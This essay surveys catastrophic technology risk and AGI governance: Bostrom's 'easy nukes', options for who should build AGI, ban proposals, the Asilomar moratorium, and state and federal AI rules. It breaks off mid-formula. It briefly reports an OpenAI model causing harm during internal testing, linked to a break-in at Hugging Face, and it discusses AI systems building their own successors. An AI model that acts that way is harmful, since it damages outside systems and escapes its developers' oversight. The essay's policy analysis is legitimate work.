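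Nick Bostrom's main example of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require rare materials, but physicists did not know in advance that they would. If anyone could have made a bomb in a kitchen from ordinary glass and metal, cities might not have survived. Other black balls would give a powerful state a reason to strike first, or give millions of people a reason to do small amounts of damage that added up to a disaster.

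Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, and the world cannot reliably stop a state from causing global harm. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

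Dissuading most of those few from using easy nukes would not be enough. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, and a programme that reformed 99.9 per cent of them would leave eight. Bostrom therefore considers much stronger policing and global governance. In an extreme version, which he calls a "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs that someone is building a weapon. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that a government could abuse these powers.

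A world government with total surveillance might also be impossible to undo. It is close to the combination that worried Caplan most, and it would be watching anyone who tried to organise against it. It could also make, on a global scale, the mistake Popper warned about. If it wrongly decided that a harmless line of research was a black ball, it might treat every scientist who objected as a threat.

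In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests two measures to try first. One is to map which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers can identify those that would end civilisation and avoid developing them. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who can find a fault without understanding every part. But mechanics know where cars fail because many cars have failed before, and nobody has that experience with technologies that end civilisations. People who want to destroy civilisation could also use a good map to find these technologies.

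Ćirković also suggests opposing totalitarianism to reduce the number of people who want destruction, because he thinks it radicalises a significant share of them. He calls this radicalisation the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. He also fears that growing surveillance could turn more people against humanity, which would then seem to justify still more surveillance. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and Ćirković calls for more research. Even if he is right, reducing the number of people who want destruction would not make the world safe from a weapon that only one of them had to use.

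Bostrom's argument exposes a difficulty for open societies, because free publication helps people correct mistakes but can also spread instructions for making a pathogen. A society can ease this problem by publishing its failures while restricting the most dangerous methods. For example, the Soviet Union could have disclosed the anthrax leak from its Sverdlovsk laboratory without revealing how to make anthrax.

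If easy nukes existed, that compromise would fail, and a panopticon might be the lesser evil. But nobody has shown that such a technology is coming. A government that waits for better evidence can still expand surveillance later, but if it builds the full system too early, the people operating it may no longer let anyone question whether it was necessary.

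## Who should build artificial general intelligence?

The usual candidates to build AGI are competing companies, a single Western project, an international project, and companies whose shares anyone in the world can buy. Some researchers think nobody should build it yet. The choice affects how much time the developer has to be careful, how soon AGI arrives, how concentrated power becomes, and how easily someone could steal the model's weights. It also matters whether the rest of the world would accept the developer's authority, and whether today's powerful governments and companies would agree to the arrangement.

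### Competing companies under regulation

Several companies are competing to build AGI, and governments could keep this arrangement under stricter rules. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that rival companies employ people with the skill and motive to expose one another's malpractice. Companies also have to sell their best systems to keep up with competitors, which gives other people access to powerful AI.

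The main danger is the race between companies, since each has a reason to skip any precaution that its rivals skip. Hadshar and Davidson answer that governments can regulate this, for example by requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. A rule that binds every competitor removes most of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. But an American rule would not bind Chinese companies, and Hadshar and Davidson admit that good regulation of catastrophic risks is hard.

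One company might also pull so far ahead that it had no real competitors. They suggest that governments could prevent this by making the leader sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. This would limit the company's lead, but every sale would create another copy for someone to steal.

A company can also pause development voluntarily. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, a spokesperson then said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. This is some evidence that a leading company will pause alone under pressure, but the company decides how long a voluntary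 pause lasts.

### One Western project

Governments could instead merge the Western companies' projects, or close all but the leading one. The resulting project would be mainly American and would work closely with the US government.

A merger would end most of the racing among Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is much less clear. Pooling the West's chips could give the United States a longer lead, and therefore more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the project's model weights, or blockade Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

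A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. Suppose each of four companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its model weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, so a merged project would be safer if its own chance were lower than that. Its chance might be higher, because such a valuable target would attract earlier and stronger attacks. Governments could also require very strong security from private companies. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably stop more of the weaker thieves but might not stop China.

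Hadshar and Davidson's main concern is power. A single project would have no Western rival able to check its claims or find a secret loyalty in its models. Its designers could require it to share its models with many companies to adapt and sell, and could restrict its right to make money or lobby politicians. But a later government could drop these restrictions, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling its products to survive. They have seen no plan that would reliably stop the project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough. They therefore think centralising is probably harmful, though they are very unsure.

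Someone who favours a single project can reply that limits on a dictator won't help people if a misaligned AI kills them. Hadshar and Davidson accept that this could change their answer. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, and a reader who puts it at 50 per cent has a much stronger reason to centralise, provided the project would use its lead to be careful.

They also reject the claim that AGI development will inevitably end up in one project. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit.

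### An international project

If several governments ran an AGI project together, it would be harder for any one of them to use AGI to dominate the others. William MacAskill sets out a design for such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI.

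MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that to gain a lead long enough for the project to stop and start. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive a share of the project, access to some of its models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would shut all other countries out of trade in AI. China could join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse.

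The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and new members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could win ordinary votes on its own. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

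The condition about the founders matters because the United States could have more than two-thirds of the votes on its own. If only issued voting shares count, it would start with at least 52/77 of the votes, or 68 per cent. It would keep that percentage even if companies bought all of the last 23 per cent of shares, because companies would get no votes. But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision and leaves out the founders' agreement, so the United States might control everything.

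MacAskill adds two technical safeguards against an American seizure. Leaders of every founding country could switch off the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted weights and could unlock them only if six agreed. However, operators normally have to unlock a model's weights to run it, so a government that took over a working data centre might still find a usable copy. MacAskill also concedes that the United States might not accept the off switches.

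His precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts its history. The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a network that served only rich ones. In 1964, only two years after Congress passed a law to begin the work, it signed temporary agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States started with about 60 per cent of the votes, but the most important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so it needed some support from its allies. By 1969 the network covered every continent.

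Intelsat's permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The Americans had accepted this loss of influence in advance because they expected their technological lead to shrink. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. But an American lead in AGI might grow during those five years, and a country far ahead of everyone else would have little reason to give up votes. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that such a project could start quickly, but much weaker evidence that its members could renegotiate it.

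A growing lead might also turn the project into a government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a case in which AGI rapidly leads to superintelligence controlled by the project's board. The board might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It would be governing the world even though nobody had set out to create a world government. This is a reason for several governments to run the project rather than one, since the others could oppose a member that became authoritarian. It is also a reason to keep each country's number of votes fixed, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

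Forethought also uses this possibility to argue for a coalition of democracies instead of a global vote. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. This is a poor reason to leave most people out, because if the project ended up governing the world, more than 7 billion people outside the founding countries would have to obey it, and the variety of opinion inside those countries would help them little. MacAskill agrees that his plan underrepresents most of humanity, but thinks it may be the best that the United States would accept.

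A project with nine founders could also be slow, and spies would have more targets. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that keeping the technology from spreading might be impossible, which alone could rule the idea out. Choosing allies that already share secrets reduces the problem. MacAskill himself has become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

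### Open global investment

Bostrom would rely on company law instead of a treaty. In his model, one or more AGI companies sell shares to people, pension funds and governments worldwide, including those of rival states. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to nationalise them, force out foreign owners or impose punitive taxes. To make this promise harder to break, the companies could put data centres in several countries and let a large enough group of foreign governments switch off the American ones.

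Bostrom expects influential people who own shares to defend the companies' property. He also thinks a country that can buy into the leading project has less reason to sabotage it or race recklessly against it, though he admits this would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects.

The model's great advantage is that much of it already exists. When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, anyone could buy shares in Meta or Google's parent company, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in what The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* calls a record-setting debut. Before the listing, Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported an expected valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

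Bostrom argues that open investment would also be more equal than a project owned by one country. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If a fraction *p* of the world's people own a project equally and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project they owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that ownership of the world's shares is slightly less unequal, with a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92.

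The figure of 0.96 is correct, but the estimate for shares is shaky. Bostrom starts from a coefficient of 0.89 for all wealth and raises it a little, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The true figure could easily be higher. If a fraction *p* of people own all the shares, and the coefficient among those owners is *g*, the coefficient for the world is

1 − *p*(1 − *g*).

Suppose one person in five owns shares, directly or through a pension. A world figure of 0.91 then requires *g*, the coefficient among shareholders, to be 0.55. In the United States the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of shares, so the American coefficient would be 0.53 even if the other 99 per cent all owned equal amounts, which they do not. The coefficient among the world's shareholders is probably well above 0.55. If it were 0.8, the world figure would be 0.96, the same as for the American project.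 Open investment would still spread ownership across many more countries, but the claim that ownership would be more equal is unproven.

Owning shares is also different from controlling the company. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and some founders' shares carry 1,000. If those founders' shares made up 1 per cent of the total and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Many investors also own shares through funds, whose managers vote for them. Three American firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large companies of the S&P 500 index. Bostrom compares the managers to elected representatives, although investors, unlike voters, have more influence if they have more money.

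A more serious problem would arise if the company became stronger than the government regulating it. Forethought considers a private company the developer least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. Bostrom's protections against expropriation would weaken the government's power to take it over. He replies that the government could still forbid a product or halt development, and that dividing power between a company and a government is safer than leaving it all with either one. This is convincing only while officials can understand and stop what the company is doing. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and expects people to need something different afterwards.

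### Nobody, for now

Yudkowsky and Soares think the choice of developer hardly matters, because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. To accompany their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they published a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which a new international agency would enforce a ban on building one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a revised version by researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replaces the agency's 15-member council with one that initially consists of the United States and China.

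Both drafts forbid using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, and require supervision of training runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a facility that inspectors monitor. People could keep using existing AI, and governments could permit specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars.

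The drafts also ban some research, although Scher and colleagues call such bans controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After four years at that rate, a developer would need only 1/81 as much, so a limit on computing power alone would soon stop working.

Their ban is supposed to end. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, expert agreement on methods for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project that the whole world could monitor. The eventual developer might then resemble MacAskill's project, but with China at the centre of the agreement.

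The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controlled, and strong public support for building it. Bloomberg reported the statement's launch in October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement does not define consensus, and the same gap has allowed both sides of the gene editing dispute to claim public support.

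The greatest difficulty with a ban is that careless countries would take the lead if only careful ones obeyed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore want the ban to cover the whole world. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), their institute's outline of the plan, lists sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence as ways to enforce it.

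Such a ban could start a war, and a government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people might control superintelligence. They think cheating would be hard because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips and skills that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have. This argument is stronger for secret training than for secret research, which may not need a large data centre that inspectors could find. They admit that governments do not yet want such an agreement, and that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the ban so they can build superintelligence themselves. A long ban would also bring the deaths that Bostrom includes in his timing model.

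MIRI suggests reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would start tracking their own chips. They would later warn each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

### Room to change course

Someone who is unsure which developer is best should also ask how easily people could switch to another one.

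| | Regulated companies | One Western project | International project | Open investment | Ban for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Racing, unless rules bind everyone | Less racing at home, unclear effect on China | Time to pause, if its lead is long | Depends on the number of companies | Most time for research, if it holds |
| Speed | Fast | Pooled chips, but more bureaucracy | Larger training runs, but slower decisions | Fast | Slowest, perhaps by decades |
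| Power | A few companies | Most concentrated | Shared, with the US dominant | Large shareholders and the host government | Strong powers for the enforcers |
| Theft | Several targets | One well-defended target | More governments with access | Depends on the number of companies | Fewer new models to steal |
| Legitimacy | Nobody elected the companies | One country's voters at best | Several countries' voters | Anyone with money to invest | Unclear outside the US |
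| Feasibility | Exists now | The US could do it alone | The US must share some control | Partly exists now | The US and China must agree |
| Changing course | Possible until one company is too far ahead | Hard | Possible while founders can stop it | Harder by design | Possible if both powers agree |

A government can merge several companies into one project much more easily than it can split one project into several. By the time it wanted a split, the people running the project might control the most powerful AI in the world and have close allies in the government. Keeping several companies therefore has quasi-option value, as long as their race leaves enough time to merge them. Open investment deliberately gives up some of this flexibility, because a promise never to nationalise a company reassures investors only if the government would find that promise hard to break.

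Members would review the proposed ban every three years, and any country could leave with 12 months' notice, although the others could first take steps to make sure it couldn't build superintelligence. The United States and China could each veto fundamental changes, so either could block an agreement to lift the ban.

Governments may find it harder to start a ban late than to end one early. If a developer has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, inspectors will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues add that chips will spread in the meantime and states may build secret data centres. A government that prefers competing companies for now can keep the option of a ban open by tracking chips and working out how to verify an agreement. Those measures would be useful under every proposal in the table.

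### Whose consent?

Everyone alive bears the risk of AGI, and very few people have had any say in who builds it. In a television interview in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered that no one had, as reported in HotNews' *Șeful unei companii de top din Silicon Valley*.

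The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans with its statement on superintelligence. Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. On another question, 73 per cent favoured robust regulation and only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because some of the 95 per cent may have no opinion, or may want their country to get there first under some rules. The poll is reasonable evidence that most Americans want caution, even though a campaigning organisation published it. It does not show which developer they would trust, or what the other 96 per cent of the world's people think.

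On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers. They cite recent cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI might destroy humanity.

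A Californian judge could halt five American companies while Chinese ones carried on, so a victory for the plaintiffs would have the same weakness as any ban that covers only one country. The nonprofits were not elected either. But a lawsuit lets people challenge the companies without owning shares in them or waiting for an election.

Another dispute that month was over whether people should hand decisions to AI at all, whoever builds it. Altman said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", that was a terrible sales pitch. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Three days later Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity might eventually need to let superintelligent systems make certain decisions.

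Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he noted that defenders of autocracy have always claimed that it makes better and faster decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* adds that he wanted governments, companies and individuals to share decisions about how much AI does by itself. He also accused other companies of talking about human agency while selling much the same automation.

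The Straits Times points out that he did not address his earlier remarks. In February he said that people would want to turn things over to AI when lives and safety were at stake, which is consistent with his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. This prediction is harder to reconcile with his reply, although predicting something doesn't mean wanting it.

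The distinction between tasks and government is sound for cars and drugs but least clear for building AI. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each version speeds up the development of the next. Amodei agrees that it would not be safe to let Claude build new frontier models entirely by itself, and that "we may want limits", but he has not said where they should be. Anthropic could end up letting Claude do so through ordinary decisions about who writes which software, and nobody outside the company would have a vote on them.

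## What can rules do before and after the point of no return?

Before an irreversible step, rules can prevent it, delay it or keep it small. Afterwards they can limit further damage, compensate victims and punish whoever was responsible, but they cannot restore what people have lost. Governments therefore have to write the most important rules early, when Collingridge says they know too little to write them well.

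### Collingridge's remedies

Collingridge responded to this problem by advising people to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. He assumed that people would make mistakes with any new technology, and he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. In a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge calls a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and undo the harm at little expense.

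Genus and Stirling set out the more specific remedies Collingridge drew from this. Societies should keep several technologies in use, so that they can give one up without losing the service it provides. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, they should prefer options with low fixed costs, because they lose less by scrapping them. They should keep looking for errors as long as a technology is in use, with the help of critics who don't profit from it. Collingridge was also wary of large units that take years to build and need special infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations. A city that relies on a single huge plant may have to keep it running even if it is dangerous, whereas it could close one of a hundred small generators at once.

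He described one way dependence grows without anyone choosing it, the "hedging circle". Planners who fear an electricity shortage build more power stations than they expect to need. The plentiful supply encourages people to use more electricity, which seems to prove the planners right. Companies that build AI data centres ahead of demand could end up in the same circle.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much to spend. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. He suggests a more modest rule, that at least one of the options under development should be easy to correct. This is sensible for ordinary technologies. But if a mistake could end civilisation, a rough idea of the worst outcome is enough to justify paying a lot for the ability to correct it.

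Collingridge also wanted groups with different interests to share power over a technology, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide which groups count as affected. AGI would affect everyone, and if every group in the world had a veto, hardly any decision would pass.

### Matching the tool to the danger

Governments have several tools for putting these remedies into practice, and each works better against some kinds of irreversibility than others.

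| Tool | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban | Any irreversible step nobody has taken yet | One country or company can ignore it |
| Small contained trial | Technologies that spread by themselves | Some effects appear only at full scale |
| Staged release | Dangerous knowledge and growing dependence | Fails if the first stage gives everything away |
| Approval that expires | Dependence and concentrated power | Officials may renew it out of habit |
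| Tested shutdown | Dependence and loss of control over AI | Cannot reach copies that other people hold |
| Liability | Harms that leave victims alive and the developer solvent | Victims get paid only after the harm |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers too poor to pay for the damage they do | Insurers can't price or cover the largest losses |

A staged release of an AI model might begin with a few hundred security researchers, who use it on the developer's computers. The public would get access later. The developer would publish the weights last, if at all, and this is the only stage it could not reverse.

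An approval that expires makes stopping the default. If a permit for solar geoengineering lapses every five years, supporters have to win a vote to continue, rather than opponents having to win one to stop. The law would need to provide for a gradual wind-down, however, because stopping abruptly could cause termination shock.

Shutdown procedures need practice. A hospital that switched off its AI systems for an afternoon would learn whether its staff could manage without them, with far less harm than if it found out in an emergency.

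Liability works well for many ordinary products, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It fails when the damage is much more than the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $20 billion makes a product with a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worth ten times its price. But the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, so its expected payments are only $200 million. If it considers only its own costs, it will not buy the precaution.

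Compulsory insurance could correct this if an insurer covered the whole trillion, because the premium would then be at least $10 billion and the precaution would look cheap by comparison. But no insurer could easily pay out that much, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to use in setting the price. A tax charged before any disaster, like the one Acemoglu and Lensman propose, at least collects the money while the company still has it. If nobody survives, nobody can sue or be sued, so the threat of a lawsuit adds no deterrent beyond the fear of dying.

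### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists once voluntarily paused promising research while they worked out how to do it safely. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg and others at Stanford University learned to join DNA from different organisms into what is called recombinant DNA. Researchers could then put the new DNA into bacteria, which copied it. Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into the bacterium *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment because colleagues were worried that *E. coli* lives in the human gut.

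In April 1974 Berg met a small group of scientists at MIT, including James Watson. They published a letter that July asking for a moratorium until an international meeting could assess the dangers. The moratorium covered only the experiments they feared most, which TIME's *Doomsday* describes as work with animal tumour viruses and work that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

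The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. A harmless experiment needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while a riskier one needed sealed cabinets and filtered air. They postponed the most dangerous experiments altogether. In their *Summary Statement*, Berg and the other organisers expected people to re-examine periodically which precautions each type of experiment needed as containment improved.

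The statement described biological barriers as the most important protection. Researchers would use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and carry the new DNA on molecules that could not move to other hosts. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. For one class of experiments, the guidelines required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA in conditions outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so a spill of that size might still leave about 10,000 bacteria carrying the DNA. This helps explain why the guidelines also required physical barriers and restricted large volumes.

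The rules became looser as evidence accumulated. In one experiment, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of the 1970s, and within a few years most experiments needed no special permission. The delay had yielded information with little loss, as the theory of quasi-option value recommends.

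Several conditions made restraint easy. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and Katja Grace notes in her case study of Asilomar that it was only a few years old. NIH paid for much of the American research, so a scientist who ignored the rules risked losing future grants. NIH also helped fund the meeting, according to the National Academy of Sciences' reprint of the statement. Commercial pressure was modest because nobody had yet found a practical application, according to the statement's introduction. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, did not open until 1976. The moratorium also covered only a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, which is a small sacrifice compared with stopping a whole industry.

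Historians and participants still disagree about whether Asilomar succeeded. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes three views: that scientists successfully regulated themselves, that they frightened the public needlessly, and that a small and powerful group was promoting itself. The dangers turned out to be much smaller than feared, which favours the second view, but nobody could have known this in 1974.

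A stronger criticism is that the organisers set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering for weapons, and no agreement among university scientists could have stopped it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose and lift the moratorium. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made Harvard delay some of its experiments until a panel of residents had reviewed them. The panel approved the work with some extra precautions.

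AI resembles recombinant DNA in that only a handful of developers can build the most advanced models, but the other conditions are missing. The leading companies have many investors, and they would lose enormous revenue by stopping. Their nearest equivalent to a shared funder is the small group of firms that make advanced chips.

### State laws on AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 largely follows them.

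| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Before release | Published safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus a filing with the state | Published safety practices and a filing with the state |
| During use | Protection for whistleblowers | New filing every two years | Protection for whistleblowers, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
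| After an incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report to the state |

Much of this applies before anyone is hurt, but it produces information without blocking anything. None of the three states requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. New York comes closest, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without making its filing, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains.

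The Illinois audits add the most because an outside auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. An early version of the New York bill also required outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A yearly audit could still miss a lot at a company that changes its systems every few months.

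The penalties are small. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's yearly revenue.

Reporting rules also depend on the developer understanding what has happened. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the alert in June 2026, so under this rule the 72 hours might not have started until after the break-in at Hugging Face. Reports are still useful for learning from small failures, if the law covers them.

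### The federal framework

The federal government has gone further than the states in practice, though not in its formal rules. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on how good they are at cyberattacks. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

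Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, and argues the point at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed. Developers had now seen what might happen if they refused a request, even though no single step amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

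This convincingly describes how releases now work, but it does not show that reviewing models before release is wrong. The larger problem is secrecy, because the administration finished the framework in August and has refused to publish it. Conner gives the example of a president who secretly lets one political party use a new model before an election and excludes the other. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that pre-release reviews are reasonable but wants published thresholds and deadlines. She points out that the government has long published how strong encryption must be to need an export licence, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

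Review before release is early enough for open-weight models, but too late for a model that does harm during internal testing, as an OpenAI model did in July.

### Who has to prove what?

Bills in Congress would give officials firmer legal authority to stop a model, but they differ over who must prove what before officials can use it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand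 a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, uses nearly the same threshold but reverses the sequence. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt a model. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says officials would also have to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider the harm to the developer.

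A simple calculation shows how much proof it makes sense to demand. Let *p* be the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe if it keeps running, *C* the damage it would do, and *H* the cost of halting a model that was safe after all. If halting the model prevents the catastrophe, it is worthwhile when

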